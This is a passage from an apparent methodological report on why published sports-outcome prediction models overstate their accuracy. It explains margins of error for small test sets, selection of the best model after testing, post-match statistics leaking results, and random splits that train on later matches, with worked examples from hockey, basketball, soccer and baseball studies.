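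Bunker and Susnjak accept the 91.8% and attribute the increase from 60% to three improvements: three times as many inputs, twice as many matches, and ensembles, which combine several models. Earlier hockey research casts doubt on all three. Weissbock found that going from three inputs to 12 brought no significant gain. Models in the thesis that were trained on up to seven seasons and tested on the next scored 58.7% at best. The 60.25% from Weissbock and Inkpen already came from an ensemble. Gu and colleagues also had data on individual players, which the earlier models lacked and which may well have helped. But bookmakers can also take players into account, and better inputs can raise accuracy only as far as the results are predictable.

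The alternative is that the test was flawed. The model may have used post-match information, or a random split may have trained it on games played after those it was predicting. To judge this, a reader needs to know what the inputs were, when they became available, and how the researchers chose the test games. The review only partly describes the inputs, listing past results, information about the opponent, player statistics and rankings, and 26 measures of team performance, all from the 2007–08 to 2016–17 seasons. It doesn't say whether the performance measures came from earlier games or from the game being predicted, or how Gu and colleagues divided the data. It also gives the number of matches as 1,230, which is one full NHL season, whereas ten seasons would contain almost 12,000.

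Gu and colleagues list moving averages of team and player statistics among their ideas for future work. This may mean that the study used each game's own statistics, which are known only after it ends, instead of averages from earlier games. It could equally mean that the study used season averages and the researchers wanted to give recent games more weight.

The cap therefore shows that the 91.8% needs an explanation, but it doesn't show which explanation is right. An accuracy below the cap can also come from a flawed test. If a flaw raised a hockey model's accuracy from 54% to 60%, its score would look just like those of the best properly tested models.

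## How much can one season or one tournament show?

When a test covers few games, luck can raise a model's measured accuracy as much as a flaw in the test can. A hockey model that gets 54% of games right in the long run has about a one-in-seven chance of scoring 60% or better on 100 games. Over a full NHL season of 1,230 games, the chance is less than one in 10,000.

### The margin of error

Suppose a model has a probability p of getting any one match right. Each prediction scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the average score is p. The variance, meaning the average squared distance from p, is

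p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p² = p(1 − p).

If the matches are independent, their variances add up, and the number of correct predictions in n matches has a variance of np(1 − p). Accuracy is that number divided by n, which divides the variance by n². The square root of the result is the standard error, a measure of how far a measured accuracy typically falls from the true one:

standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n).

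In about 95% of tests, the measured accuracy lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true accuracy. Researchers don't know the true accuracy, so they use the measured accuracy to estimate the standard error, then report the range within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy as an approximate 95% confidence interval. The 95% describes the method, as Krishnamachari (2026) explains in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*. If researchers repeated the test many times, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy.

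A Premier League season has 380 matches. If a model gets 55% of them right, the standard error is √(0.55 × 0.45 / 380), or 2.55 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 50% to 60%. Nine of the twelve three-class soccer results in the first table of this report fall within that range. An NBA regular season has 1,230 games, so a model with 67% accuracy has a smaller margin of error, 2.6 points either way.

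Halving the margin of error takes four times as many matches. The margin is 1.9 percentage points for Pitcan's seven seasons of Serie A (2,660 matches), about 7 points for the 2017 soccer forecasting competition (206 matches), and about 10 points for a World Cup (104 matches).

### Tests with a few dozen matches

Purucker's NFL network picked 11 of 14 winners in week 16, or 78.6%. The simple formula works badly for so few games, giving an interval from 57% to just over 100%. The Wilson interval is more reliable. It includes every possible true accuracy within 1.96 standard errors of the measured accuracy, with each standard error calculated from the possible true accuracy instead of the measured one. Here it runs from 52% to 92%.

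Always picking the home team could have done as well. *Does home advantage without crowd exist in American football?* (2021) reports that home teams won 60.2% of NFL games in 2018. A rule that is right 60% of the time will get at least 11 of 14 games (78.6%) right about one week in eight. Purucker's network did slightly worse in week 15, but later researchers have cited the 78.6% on its own.

The table gives Wilson intervals for several small tests that Bunker and Susnjak describe. Two of the game counts are inferred. Kahn tested on two late-season weeks, when all 32 NFL teams would normally play, which suggests 32 games. Delen and colleagues reported 82.9% accuracy for one season of college bowl games, which fits 29 correct predictions out of 35.

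| Test | Games | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purucker, NFL, one week | 14 | 78.6% | 52% to 92% |
| Purucker, NFL, two weeks | 28 | 75% | 57% to 87% |
| Loeffelholz, NBA | 30 | 74.3% | 57% to 87% |
| Kahn, NFL, two weeks | 32 | 75% | 58% to 87% |
| Delen, college bowl games | 35 | 82.9% | 67% to 92% |
| Huang and Chang, soccer World Cup, three-class | 64 | 62.5% | 50% to 73% |

The 68% accuracy for Champions League soccer, the highest three-class result in the field, is harder to assess. Hucaljuk and Rakipović had 96 matches from six rounds. They trained on the first three, four or five rounds and tested on the rest, so their test sets had 48, 32 or 16 matches. The margin of error is 13 percentage points for the largest test set and 23 for the smallest.

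The basketball result comes from *Predicting NBA Games Using Neural Networks* (Loeffelholz and colleagues, 2009). Its best network averaged 74.3%, against 68.7% for the newspaper USA Today, a lead of 1.7 games out of 30. Neither percentage corresponds to a whole number of games out of 30, so both must be averages. Both are multiples of 1/300, which would fit either ten different sets of 30 games or ten results on the same 30. With ten different sets, the margin of error would fall to about 5 points. However, Bunker and Susnjak describe only one set, and averaging repeated runs on the same games doesn't remove the luck in how those games turned out.

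*Construction of 2022 Qatar World Cup match result prediction model* (Song, Sun and colleagues, 2024) reports 75.42% accuracy and a validation set of 12. Its models used a team's statistics from a match to classify that match as a win or not a win for the team. The researchers left out five matches that went to extra time and entered each of the other 59 twice, once per team, so the 12 are rows of data and could come from as few as six matches.

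The 75.42% matches 89 correct out of all 118 rows. It can't come from those 12 rows alone, because nine correct would be 75% and ten would be 83.3%. Song and colleagues also used tenfold cross-validation, which tests on every row once, so they probably pooled those results. Their other published scores imply that 69 of the 118 rows were not wins, so always predicting "not a win" would have scored 58.5%.

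If the 118 rows were independent, the margin of error would be 7.8 points. But the two rows from each match are closely linked, because if one team won, the other didn't. Counting the 59 matches instead gives a margin of 11 points and an interval from 64% to 86%.

Another very small test comes from badminton. In *Prediction model and technical and tactical decision analysis of women's badminton singles*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied ten matches played by An Se-young, then the top-ranked woman. They concluded that their approach could accurately predict match outcomes, but their models predicted whether An won or lost individual rallies. They tested five algorithms on a random 10% of the data and got accuracies of 56.25%, 62.5%, 62.5%, 75% and 87.5%. All five are multiples of 1/16, so the test set probably had only 16 rallies. If so, the best algorithm got 14 right, and the 95%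 confidence interval for its accuracy is 64% to 97%.

### Comparing two models on the same matches

A fair comparison of two models takes fewer matches if both predict the same ones, because much of the luck then affects both. A big upset, for example, usually makes both wrong. The difference in their accuracy comes from the matches that one gets right and the other gets wrong.

McNemar's test, which Krishnamachari recommends for this kind of comparison, uses only those matches. Let b be the number that only model A got right, and c the number that only model B got right. If the models are equally good, each of these matches is as likely to favour A as B, and

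(b − c)² / (b + c)

will exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time. A larger value is evidence that one model really is better.

Suppose two models predict the same Premier League season, and on 38 of the 380 matches only one of them is right. Model A is right on 23 of these and model B on 15, so A's accuracy is 2.1 percentage points higher. McNemar's test gives (23 − 15)² / 38, or about 1.7, which is below the 3.84 needed for significance at the 5% level. A would need to be right on at least 26 of the 38, a lead of 3.7 points in accuracy. If each model had predicted a different set of 380 matches, the results could not be paired, and the lead would have to be about 7 points.

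The formula is unreliable when the models disagree on only a few matches, but treating each disagreement as a coin flip works instead. Suppose Loeffelholz's network and USA Today had disagreed on just two games and the network had been right on both. Two equally good forecasters would split 2–0, one way or the other, half the time. They would split 5–0 about 6% of the time, so even if the network had been right in every disagreement, it would have needed at least six of them to pass the usual 5% threshold.

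Penn and colleagues' tennis model got 12 fewer matches right than the bookmakers, out of 1,684. If only one of the two was right on 10% of matches, or 168, the gap would have to be at least 26 to be statistically significant. Their result is therefore compatible with a model as good as the bookmakers, but also with one about two percentage points worse. Krishnamachari advises researchers who want to claim that two methods are equally good to decide in advance how large a gap they would still call "the same", and then check that the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin.

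Researchers can also calculate how many matches they need before they start. Each match adds 1, −1 or 0 to the difference between two models. If they differ in correctness on 10% of matches, the standard deviation of these values is about √0.10, or 0.316. Krishnamachari gives a formula for the number of observations needed for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference Δ when the standard deviation is s:

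n ≈ 7.85 × s² / Δ².

A one-point gap requires 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.01², or 7,850 matches, more than twenty Premier League seasons. A two-point gap requires a quarter as many, about 2,000 matches or just over five seasons. If the models differ on 20% of matches instead of 10%, both match counts double.

Datasets of this size exist. *The relationship between team ability and home advantage* (Ramchandani, Millar and Wilson, 2021) used 9,120 Premier League matches from 24 seasons. But a researcher who tests on one season has little chance of detecting a one-point improvement, and many differences between published models are no larger than that.

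### Picking the best model after the test

The calculations so far apply only if researchers chose their model before they saw its test score. But they often test several models and report the best. If ten models are equally good, one will still score highest, partly because the test matches happened to suit it.

If ten equally accurate models make independent errors, the highest score among them will be, on average, about 1.54 standard errors above their true accuracy. For a Premier League season and a true accuracy of 55%, that is 3.9 percentage points, so the highest score would average almost 59%.

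Real models aren't independent, because they usually learn from the same data and miss the same upsets. If whether one model is right has a correlation of r with whether another is right, for every pair of models, the gain is multiplied by √(1 − r). When two models are each 55% accurate and only one of them is right on 10% of matches, the correlation is about 0.8, which reduces the gain by more than half. The table gives the average gain on a 380-match season.

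| Models tested | Gain if independent | Gain with a correlation of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 points | 0.6 points |
| 5 | 3.0 points | 1.3 points |
| 10 | 3.9 points | 1.8 points |
| 20 | 4.8 points | 2.1 points |
| 100 | 6.4 points | 2.9 points |

A gain of one or two percentage points is as large as the advantage many papers report over a baseline, though it can't turn 60% accuracy into 90%. The baseline usually doesn't get this gain because researchers score only one version of it.

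Zdravevski and Kulakov trained every algorithm in WEKA, a free machine-learning toolkit, on one NBA season and tested them all on the next. The best algorithm was 72.8% accurate. If 50 equally good algorithms were tested on 1,230 games, picking the best result would overstate accuracy by about 3 percentage points if their results were independent, or 1.3 points if the results had a correlation of 0.8. Subtracting either amount from 72.8% would still leave an accuracy of about 70% or more.

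Picking the best of several results matters far more in a tiny test. Yuan and colleagues' five algorithms averaged 69% on what were probably 16 rallies. If five independent algorithms were each right 70% of the time, there would be a 41% chance that at least one got 14 or more of 16 rallies right. The researchers also tried four versions of the winning algorithm, the simplest of which scored 75%. Raising that to 87.5% would require getting only two more rallies right.

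Researchers can also fit decisions other than the choice of model to the test matches. Prasetio tried four ways of dividing Premier League seasons into training and test sets and reported the accuracy of the best resulting model, 69.5%. Loeffelholz and colleagues compared two ways of averaging past statistics by checking how well each predicted the "un-played" games. Krishnamachari warns that when researchers tune a method on the same data they use for their headline result, that result measures the tuning. Researchers can avoid this bias by making such choices on a separate set of matches, called a validation set, and scoring only the final model on the test set.

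### Some seasons are unusual

A season also contains less evidence than the same number of independent matches would. Krishnamachari gives the example of a researcher who simulates a million data packets in a single run of a computer network and treats them as a million independent observations. The packets all share the conditions of that run, so the researcher has observed only one run. Matches in a season are less closely related, but each Premier League team plays 38 of them, so underrating a newly promoted club can affect 38 predictions.

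Conditions can also change for a whole league at once. One example is the share of matches won by the home team, which the table gives for ten Premier League seasons. The figures come from Football Rates' *Lowest Home Win Pct (Top Flight)*, Clarke's *Talking Tactics* (2021), BBC Sport's *Crumbling fortresses* and Global Sport Matters' *Home stadium key to victory in Premier League* (2018).

| Season | Home wins | Source |
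|---|---|---|
| 2011–12 | 45% | Global Sport Matters |
| 2012–13 | 43.7% | Football Rates |
| 2013–14 | 47% | Global Sport Matters |
| 2015–16 | 41.3% | Football Rates |
| 2018–19 | 47.6% | Clarke |
| 2019–20 | 45.3% | Clarke |
| 2020–21 | 37.9% | Football Rates |
| 2021–22 | 42.9% | Football Rates |
| 2022–23 | 48.4% | BBC Sport |
| 2024–25 | 40.8% | Football Rates |

Always picking the home team would have been right 37.9% of the time in 2020–21 and 48.4% in 2022–23. A researcher who tested a model on 2020–21 and compared it with someone else's result from 2022–23 could easily mistake a difference between seasons for a difference between models.

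Much of the variation between seasons is due to chance. Home teams won 45.7% of Premier League matches between 1992 and early 2025, according to BBC Sport. With 380 matches a season, chance alone would put most seasons between about 41% and 51%, and only 2020–21 is clearly outside that range. In the NFL, home teams won 51% of games in 1972 and 62% in 1973, but with about 180 games in each season, the two confidence intervals overlap.

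The 2020–21 season was unusual because the pandemic kept most spectators away. *A Bayesian bivariate conditional Poisson regression for goal dependence* (2026) gives the average Premier League attendance as 462, down from 38,181 two years earlier. Home teams scored 1.35 goals per match and visitors 1.34. Clarke notes that visiting teams won more matches than home teams for the first time in a Premier League season. *A complete season with attendance restrictions confirms the relevant contribution of spectators* compares 3,898 matches from 2020–21 with those from the previous five full seasons played in front of crowds, and finds that home wins fell by far more than chance would explain.

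A model trained on earlier seasons would have learned to expect a home advantage that had largely disappeared. Its score for 2020–21 would probably have been lower than for a normal season. A model that ignored the venue might have beaten it, and a researcher with no other test season could have concluded that home advantage was a useless input.

Even when a change has an obvious cause, a small sample can make it hard to measure. Sedeaud, De Larochelambert and colleagues (2021), in *The COVID-19 Pandemic Impact on Away and Home Victories*, used the same interval formula for matches with and without crowds. In English club rugby, the home-win share fell from 55.8% with crowds to 45.8% without them, and they concluded that home advantage had vanished. But the margin of error for the matches without crowds was 12.8 points, so the interval runs from 33% to 59% and includes the earlier 55.8%.

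Across the ten seasons in the table, the home-win share has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, whereas luck alone would produce about 2.55. If the rest reflects real changes between seasons, one season of 380 matches estimates the long-run home-win share about as well as 220 independent matches would, and the margin of error is 6.5 points instead of 5. Without 2020–21, the standard deviation falls to 2.7, close to what luck would produce. Ten seasons are too few for a precise estimate, and changes between seasons could affect a more complex model more or less than this.

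Testing on part of a season is also risky because the share of home wins can change as the season goes on. Giles, in *Is the decrease in home wins in the Premier League the new normal?*, found that in each of six consecutive seasons home teams won more often from the 28th round onwards than earlier in the season, by 3.6% on average. A researcher who trains on the first two-thirds of a season and tests on the rest would therefore be testing under slightly different conditions. The share can vary much more over shorter periods. Sky Sports' *Home advantage is on the wane in the Premier League* reports that home teams won only four of 21 matches (19%) in a two-week period in February 2026, compared with 42% for the season.

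### Are old seasons still relevant?

Sky Sports reports that home advantage in English soccer has been declining for over a century. Researchers may cite changes like this to defend testing on only the latest season. Such changes are a reasonable argument against training a model on very old matches, but a much weaker one against testing it on more seasons.

A researcher can keep the training data recent and still test on many seasons. To predict 2015–16, the model would learn from the previous five seasons. To predict 2016–17, the researcher would drop the oldest season, add 2015–16 and retrain the model. Ten test seasons would give 3,800 predictions, each from a model trained only on matches from about the previous five years.

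This procedure tests a method of building models rather than a single trained model, and the method is usually what a paper makes claims about. Old test seasons could still mislead if the game has since changed in a way that affects how well the method works, or if an important input wasn't available then. If papers published the score for each season alongside a baseline's score for the same matches, readers could see whether the advantage has grown or faded.

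The researcher can then treat each season's gap between the model and the baseline as one observation. If exactly one of the two is right on 10% of matches, luck alone makes the gap vary by about 1.6 points from season to season. The margin of error is about 3.2 points for a single season and 1.2 for the average of ten. Ten seasons are usually enough to detect a true advantage of two points, but a one-point advantage would go undetected more than half the time.

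## Did the model use information from the match it was predicting?

Testing on ten seasons reduces the effect of luck, but it can't help if a model's inputs reveal who won. Such a model will score well in every season, but nobody can use it before a match. The problem is easiest to see in basketball, where a game's statistics add up to the final score.

### How a box score reveals the winner

A box score is the table of a match's statistics, and it is complete only when the match ends. In basketball it counts field goals (all shots made in play), three-pointers (the field goals from long range) and free throws. A field goal is worth two points, a three-pointer adds one more, and a free throw is worth one, so

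points = 2 × field goals + three-pointers + free throws.

Deleting the final score does not hide the result if these three numbers remain for both teams. Logistic regression could predict every winner correctly with weights of 2, 1 and 1 for the home team and −2, −1 and −1 for the visitors.

Other statistics reveal part of the result. A team gets a defensive rebound when it collects the ball after an opponent's missed shot, so its total depends heavily on how often the opponent misses. Suppose each team takes 90 shots, and the home team misses 45 while the visitors miss 52. If the defending side collects three-quarters of all misses, the home team gets 39 defensive rebounds and the visitors get about 34. Both teams rebounded equally well, but the home team has more rebounds because its opponents missed more often, which is also why it won.

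### The same games at half-time and at the end

One study can be used to measure how much these statistics add. In *Integration of machine learning XGBoost and SHAP models*, Ouyang, Li and colleagues (2024) collected data on 3,710 NBA games from the 2020–21 to 2022–23 seasons. For each game, they calculated the difference between the home and visiting teams on 11 statistics, including shooting percentages, rebounds and turnovers. They then trained seven algorithms separately on the statistics from the first half, the first three quarters and the full game. The table gives the accuracy of four of the seven, including XGBoost, a form of gradient boosting.

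| Algorithm | Half-time | Three quarters | Full game |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 72.0% | 79.8% | 93.3% |
| Logistic regression | 71.5% | 78.5% | 91.4% |
| Nearest neighbours | 69.7% | 74.1% | 84.7% |
| Decision tree | 68.7% | 72.1% | 82.7% |

With half-time data, all seven algorithms had accuracies within about three percentage points of one another. Using data from the full game raised their accuracy by 14 to 22 points. The full-game models fell short of 100% partly because the researchers had removed the numbers of shots made and kept only the percentages, so the models couldn't add up the score.

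The half-time prediction is a legitimate kind of forecast, since its statistics are available at half-time. Its accuracy is only slightly higher than the 69.6% that TeamRankings achieved before games in 2010–11. Half a game's statistics don't directly measure how strong the teams were before the game, and a forecaster who combined the two kinds of information would probably do better than one who used either alone. Ouyang and colleagues call the full-game version "post-game prediction" and say that it has less practical value than the others.

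Their worked example is Game 2 of the 2023 NBA finals, which the Denver Nuggets lost 108–111 at home to the Miami Heat. The model's output for a Denver win was 0.35 at half-time, 0.90 after three quarters and −0.59 at the end. If these are log-odds, as the negative value suggests, they correspond to chances of 59%, 71% and 36%. The model therefore favoured Denver until it received the statistics from the final quarter.

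The researchers then asked what would have happened if Denver's defence had lowered Miami's three-point success rate by six percentage points, and concluded that Denver would have won. Arithmetic alone leads to the same conclusion, because Miami made 17 of 35 three-pointers and the drop would mean about two fewer baskets, or six fewer points, in a game Miami won by three. The model gives the conclusion little support. The paper reports the model's new output as 0.8956, but the paper's other figures add up to 0.0856, which corresponds to about a 52% chance of a Denver win.

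### What the highest basketball accuracies rest on

The top basketball result in Bunker and Susnjak's review, 83% accuracy, comes from a study of NBA finals by Thabtah, Zhang and Abdelhamid, who used team totals from individual games. The review lists 430 matches, but the 38 finals from 1980 to 2017 had at most seven games each, or 266 in all. The 430 are probably rows of data, with one row for each team in about 215 games.

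Each row would then contain one team's statistics and whether that team won. The team's own shooting gives its score but not its opponent's, which may be why the model reached 83% accuracy rather than close to 100%. This layout would also explain the study's main finding, that defensive rebounds were the most important factor in winning. Thabtah and colleagues concluded this after all three of their methods for choosing inputs selected defensive rebounds. In a row without the opponent's score, defensive rebounds are one of the few inputs that indicate how badly the opponent shot.

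The method that produced the best model's eight inputs did not select home advantage, which a forecaster would know in advance. This makes sense if the other inputs came from the game being predicted, since home advantage adds little once a model has the shooting percentages. Thabtah and colleagues describe their aim partly as forecasting from historical data, and the training games were in the past. But applying the model to the next final would require the team's defensive rebound total from that game, which isn't known beforehand.

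Ivanković and colleagues used box scores from 890 games over five seasons of Serbia's First B basketball league. According to Bunker and Susnjak, a neural network given the percentage of successful shots from six areas of the court reached 66.4% accuracy on the quarter of the games set aside for testing. When the researchers added rebounds, assists, steals, turnovers and blocks, accuracy rose to just under 81%, or about 32 more correct results out of roughly 222.

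These statistics seem to have come from the games being predicted, though the review doesn't say so outright. Ivanković and colleagues were investigating how shooting affected results, and they concluded that defensive rebounds and scoring under the basket were crucial to the outcome. The size of the gain is also consistent with using statistics from the same games. A shooting percentage shows how often a team's shots went in but not how many it took. A turnover takes away a chance to shoot and an offensive rebound gives the team another, so the added statistics supply much of the missing information about the number of shots.

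The first result, 66.4%, is no higher than the accuracy of an ordinary pre-game forecast. If it also came from same-game statistics, then modest accuracy doesn't prove that a model used only information from before the game.

A very high accuracy is better evidence that a model used information from the match it was predicting, but it doesn't prove that this was the cause. Ballı and Özdemir's 98.9% for EuroLeague games is the highest figure in a review by Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), *The application of artificial intelligence techniques in predicting game outcomes*. Reaching that accuracy would be unremarkable if the model had both teams' complete box scores from the game, but extraordinary otherwise. The same is true of Gu and colleagues' 91.8% in ice hockey.

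### Using earlier games only

The usual remedy is to use the same statistics from earlier games. Li and colleagues, who reported the 65.75% accuracy for baseball mentioned earlier, added up each team's statistics from the start of each season and matched the totals after each game with the result of the next one. The Houston Astros' third row for 2015 contains their totals from the first three games, including 96 plate appearances and three runs, and their share of wins, 0.333. This row is used to predict the result of the fourth game, which they won.

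With these inputs, logistic regression averaged 56.2% over the 30 teams and two kinds of neural network averaged about 55%. Only a support vector machine did much better, with 64.25% before the researchers selected inputs and 65.75% afterwards. All four methods started from the same statistics, and each row leaves out the next game's statistics. If the 65.75% is too high, as the estimated cap for baseball suggests, the more likely reason is how the researchers divided the games for testing.

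Li and colleagues also cite a study by two of their own team, Huang and Li, that reached 94.18% accuracy on the 2019 baseball season using hitting and pitching data. They don't include it among the earlier studies of next-game prediction, so they evidently regard it as a different task. The least accurate of those earlier studies, by Elfrink, reached 55.5%. Elfrink used only statistics from before each game's date, to make the test fair. Li and colleagues suggest the accuracy was low because Elfrink left out scores and winning percentages. That is possible, but 55.5% is also close to how often betting favourites win in baseball.

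*Hybrid Basketball Game Outcome Prediction Model by Integrating Data Mining Methods* (Chen, Jhou and colleagues, 2021) averaged 13 statistics over a team's previous one to six games. It left out the first six games of the season because they had too little history, and got its best results by averaging four games. Defensive rebounds were again among the most useful inputs, but here they measured how a team had been playing before the game, not how the opponent shot in the game being predicted. The model predicted points rather than winners, so there is no accuracy figure to compare with the 83%.

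Researchers can use data from the previous season instead of leaving out early games. David and colleagues, whose NFL study is in Bunker and Susnjak's review, used the previous season's averages for the first week, gave those averages 80% of the weight in the second week, and phased them out by the sixth.

Some researchers train a model on same-game statistics, then replace them with averages to make a forecast. Loeffelholz and colleagues did this for 30 "un-played" NBA games, replacing the four shooting statistics their best network used with each team's season averages. This is a fair way to make a forecast if the averages include only earlier games and the reported accuracy comes from the forecasts, not from games with real box scores.

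### When a list of inputs is misleading

A paper's list of inputs can suggest that its model used information from the match it was predicting, even when its results contradict this. In *Enhancing Basketball Game Outcome Prediction through Fused Graph Convolutional Networks*, Zhao, Du and Tan (2023) reported 71.54% accuracy for six NBA seasons. One of their 44 inputs is the efficiency differential, the gap between the points a team scores and concedes per 100 possessions. They say they calculated every input for each team in each game, from the players who took part in that game.

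A team's efficiency differential for a game is positive if it won and negative if it lost. If the inputs had included the differential from the game being predicted, a decision tree could have identified the winner almost perfectly by checking whether that number was positive. But the decision tree that Zhao and colleagues trained on all 44 inputs averaged only 68.2% accuracy, so its inputs very probably came from earlier games.

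Another result in the paper, however, suggests that the model did use same-game statistics. When the researchers ranked the inputs by importance for one season, the efficiency differential came first with a score of 0.385, and playing at home or away was among the last with 0.0007. Home advantage is useful in a real forecast, but it should score near zero if the ranking used statistics from the same game. The researchers may have ranked the inputs on one version of the data and made their predictions from another, but the paper doesn't make the timing of the statistics clear.

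Stating when each input became available would have settled the question. Without that information, a reader can check whether each input could have been known before the match. A team's average over its previous four games could have been, but its rebounds in the match being predicted could not.

### Less visible forms

Some inputs look like background information about a team but contain part of the result. A season average does this if it covers the whole season instead of stopping before the match. It can be hard to tell which kind a study used. Kahn's NFL study tested on weeks 14 and 15 of the 2003 season, and Bunker and Susnjak report that averages over the entire season gave higher accuracy than averages over the previous three weeks. If "the entire season" meant the season so far, the longer average was simply a steadier measure of team strength, but if it included weeks 14 and 15,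 every input was calculated partly from the matches being predicted.

Final standings create the same problem, and a coin-flip league shows how large it can be. Suppose each team plays 16 games and chance decides all of them, so that no real forecast can beat 50%. The winner of any given game finishes the season with that win plus its wins from 15 other coin flips, while the loser has only its 15 flips. This head start puts the winner above the loser in the final table 57% of the time and level with it 14% of the time. Someone who "predicted" each game by picking the team with the better final record, and guessed when the records were level, would be right about

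0.57 + 0.14 / 2 = 0.64

of the time. In a longer season, one game matters less. The same method would score about 56% over 82 games and 54% over 162. The gain should be smaller in a real league, where one result seldom changes the order of a strong team and a weak one, but even a few points would exceed the advantage that many papers report over a baseline.

Ratings can also leak the result, because they change after every match. In an Elo system with K set to 20, two teams that start level finish 20 points apart, with the winner ahead. If a researcher's table lists the ratings after each match instead of before it, the higher-rated team is always the winner when the teams started less than 20 points apart. The effect is larger in FiveThirtyEight's tennis ratings, where K is 131 for a player's first match, so two newcomers with equal ratings would finish 131 points apart.

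Ratings published by someone else need a date for the same reason. Danisik and colleagues used data on soccer players from the FIFA video games, and other researchers use players' estimated market values. Both are reasonable inputs if they date from before the match. If a researcher uses today's values for matches played three years ago, those values partly reflect what the players did after the matches.

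The order of the columns can also reveal the result. Tennis data often list the winner of each match first and the loser second, so a model can reach 100% accuracy by always choosing the first player. Most researchers would notice that, and the usual solution is to swap the two players at random in half of the rows. As a simple check, the first player should then win about half of the matches. But the swap must include every column that belongs to a player. If researchers swap the names and rankings but leave the ages in the original order, the model can still use the columns together to infer which player was listed first.

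Researchers may even use post-match information to decide which matches to test on. Nobody knows before kickoff which soccer matches will end in a draw, so a researcher who removes the draws has used the results to select the test set. Danisik and colleagues' 70.2% accuracy without draws was therefore measured on matches that a forecaster could not have picked out in advance. Song and colleagues similarly left out the World Cup matches that went to extra time, which nobody could have identified before kickoff.

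### Explaining a result and forecasting it

Relating a match's statistics to its result is legitimate and useful. Performance analysts, who study how teams play, do it to find out which parts of the game are associated with winning. Bunker and Susnjak note that coaches can use the findings to decide what to work on. They also note that analysts and machine-learning researchers have often worked apart, which has made their terminology unclear and inconsistent. For example, most people take "prediction" to mean a statement about the future, but in machine learning it can mean any output that a model calculates from its inputs, even when the event is over.

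In *An explainable machine learning analysis of technical and tactical indicators*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) studied all 240 matches of the 2024 Chinese Super League soccer season and correctly described their work throughout as post-match analysis. Their inputs were mostly differences between the home and away teams in statistics such as saves, fouls and expected goals (an estimate of how many goals a team's chances would normally produce), and did not include goals. They trained their models on 192 matches, and the model they chose for further analysis correctly classified 29 of the other 48 as a home win, draw or home loss.

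The model's accuracy was 60.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from 46% to 73%. This is only slightly above the usual range for three-class soccer forecasts, even though the model had a detailed record of each match, because a soccer team can create better chances and still lose. If another paper presented the same model as a forecast, its accuracy would not look suspicious.

The study also shows that a useful statistic isn't necessarily one a team should try to increase. Home teams won 56.7% of matches in which their goalkeeper made fewer saves than the visitors' goalkeeper, but only 35.8% of the others. As the researchers point out, many saves may mean that a team spent the match under pressure, so it doesn't follow that goalkeepers should save fewer shots. The same caution applies to the defensive rebounds in the NBA finals.

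The mistake is calling such an analysis a forecast or ranking its accuracy against that of forecasts. Ouyang and colleagues label their full-game model correctly, but they list the 83% from the NBA finals among other studies' predictions and conclude that their approach predicts NBA games better than existing work. Forecasting a game before it starts and calculating its result from the final box score are different tasks, so comparing their accuracies does little to show which researchers built the better model.

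A statistic can also explain past results well but be of little help in predicting future ones. In Ouyang and colleagues' full-game model, the gap in three-point percentage was the second most important input. Its standard deviation was 16.9 percentage points over the first half and 12.1 over the whole game. If shooting in the two halves were equally variable but unrelated, combining them would divide 16.9 by √2, giving 12.0, very close to the actual figure. A team that shot better than its opponent from three-point range in the first half therefore had hardly any tendency to do so in the second. If one half is so little help in predicting the other, last week's three-point shooting is unlikely to be much help in predicting tonight's.

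## Were later matches used to predict earlier ones?

A model's score can be too high even if every input was available before kickoff. If the training set includes matches played after those in the test set, the model has learned from results a real forecaster could not have known. Random splits and standard cross-validation make this almost certain because both ignore dates.

### A shuffled fixture list

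Suppose four teams play ten matches between January and March, and a researcher uses fivefold cross-validation. The software assigns each match at random to one of five groups.

| Date | Match | Winner | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 January | A v B | A | 3 |
| 10 January | C v D | D | 1 |
| 24 January | A v C | A | 5 |
| 24 January | B v D | B | 2 |
| 7 February | D v A | A | 2 |
| 7 February | C v B | C | 4 |
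| 21 February | B v A | A | 1 |
| 21 February | D v C | D | 5 |
| 7 March | C v A | A | 4 |
| 7 March | D v B | B | 3 |

The software tests on each group in turn and trains on the other four. When it tests on group 3, one of the two test matches is A v B on 10 January. The training set contains A's other four matches, all from later dates, and A won every one. A model that can tell the teams apart will therefore pick A. The pick is correct, but nobody could have based it on those four wins before the 10 January match, because A had not played them yet.

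With tenfold cross-validation on one Premier League season, a model that "predicts" a team's opening match has been trained on about 33 of the team's 37 later matches. A chronological split avoids this by training the model on earlier matches and testing it on later ones.

Bunker and colleagues point out that WEKA has a setting that keeps matches in order when it splits them once into training and test sets. Researchers still need to check that the file lists the oldest matches first. If it lists the newest first, the model will be trained on the latest matches and tested on the earliest.

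### How much can later results help?

Training on later results improves predictions of earlier matches mainly by showing how good a team turned out to be. A newly promoted club may have a low rating until November, but a model trained on its spring results can treat it as a strong team before then. This works only if the model's inputs identify the club and season, for example by name and year.

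Chance is estimated to limit the accuracy of NHL predictions to about 59% to 62%. Learning team strength from later games might therefore add a few points to a hockey model's accuracy, but it couldn't raise it to 91.8%.

Two studies discussed earlier used both random and chronological tests, with opposite results. Soto-Valero's baseball method scored 4.2 points higher in cross-validation than in the chronological test, while Cao's basketball model scored 1.9 points lower on randomly chosen games than on the following season. In both studies, the two tests covered different seasons, so some of the difference may come from how predictable those seasons were. A random split may have inflated Soto-Valero's result, but random splits clearly don't always raise accuracy by a large amount.

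The difference is even smaller in Delen and colleagues' study of college bowl games. Their best model scored 86% in cross-validation and 82.9% on the next season. On about 35 games, that is a difference of one correct prediction, which is too small to show whether shuffling helped. There is also less reason to expect a large effect here, because a team normally plays only one bowl game a year, after the regular season, so the training set would rarely contain another game from the same team's season.

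Danisik and colleagues trained their Premier League model partly on the 2015–16 season and tested it on 2013–14. Nobody could have made those forecasts in 2013, so the test doesn't show how the model would have performed then. But training on later matches probably gave the model little advantage, because results from two years later are a poor guide to a team's strength. Chelsea, for instance, finished third in 2013–14 and tenth in 2015–16. The model's 52.5% accuracy is also normal for predicting wins, draws and losses in soccer.

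### Rolling averages and neighbouring rows

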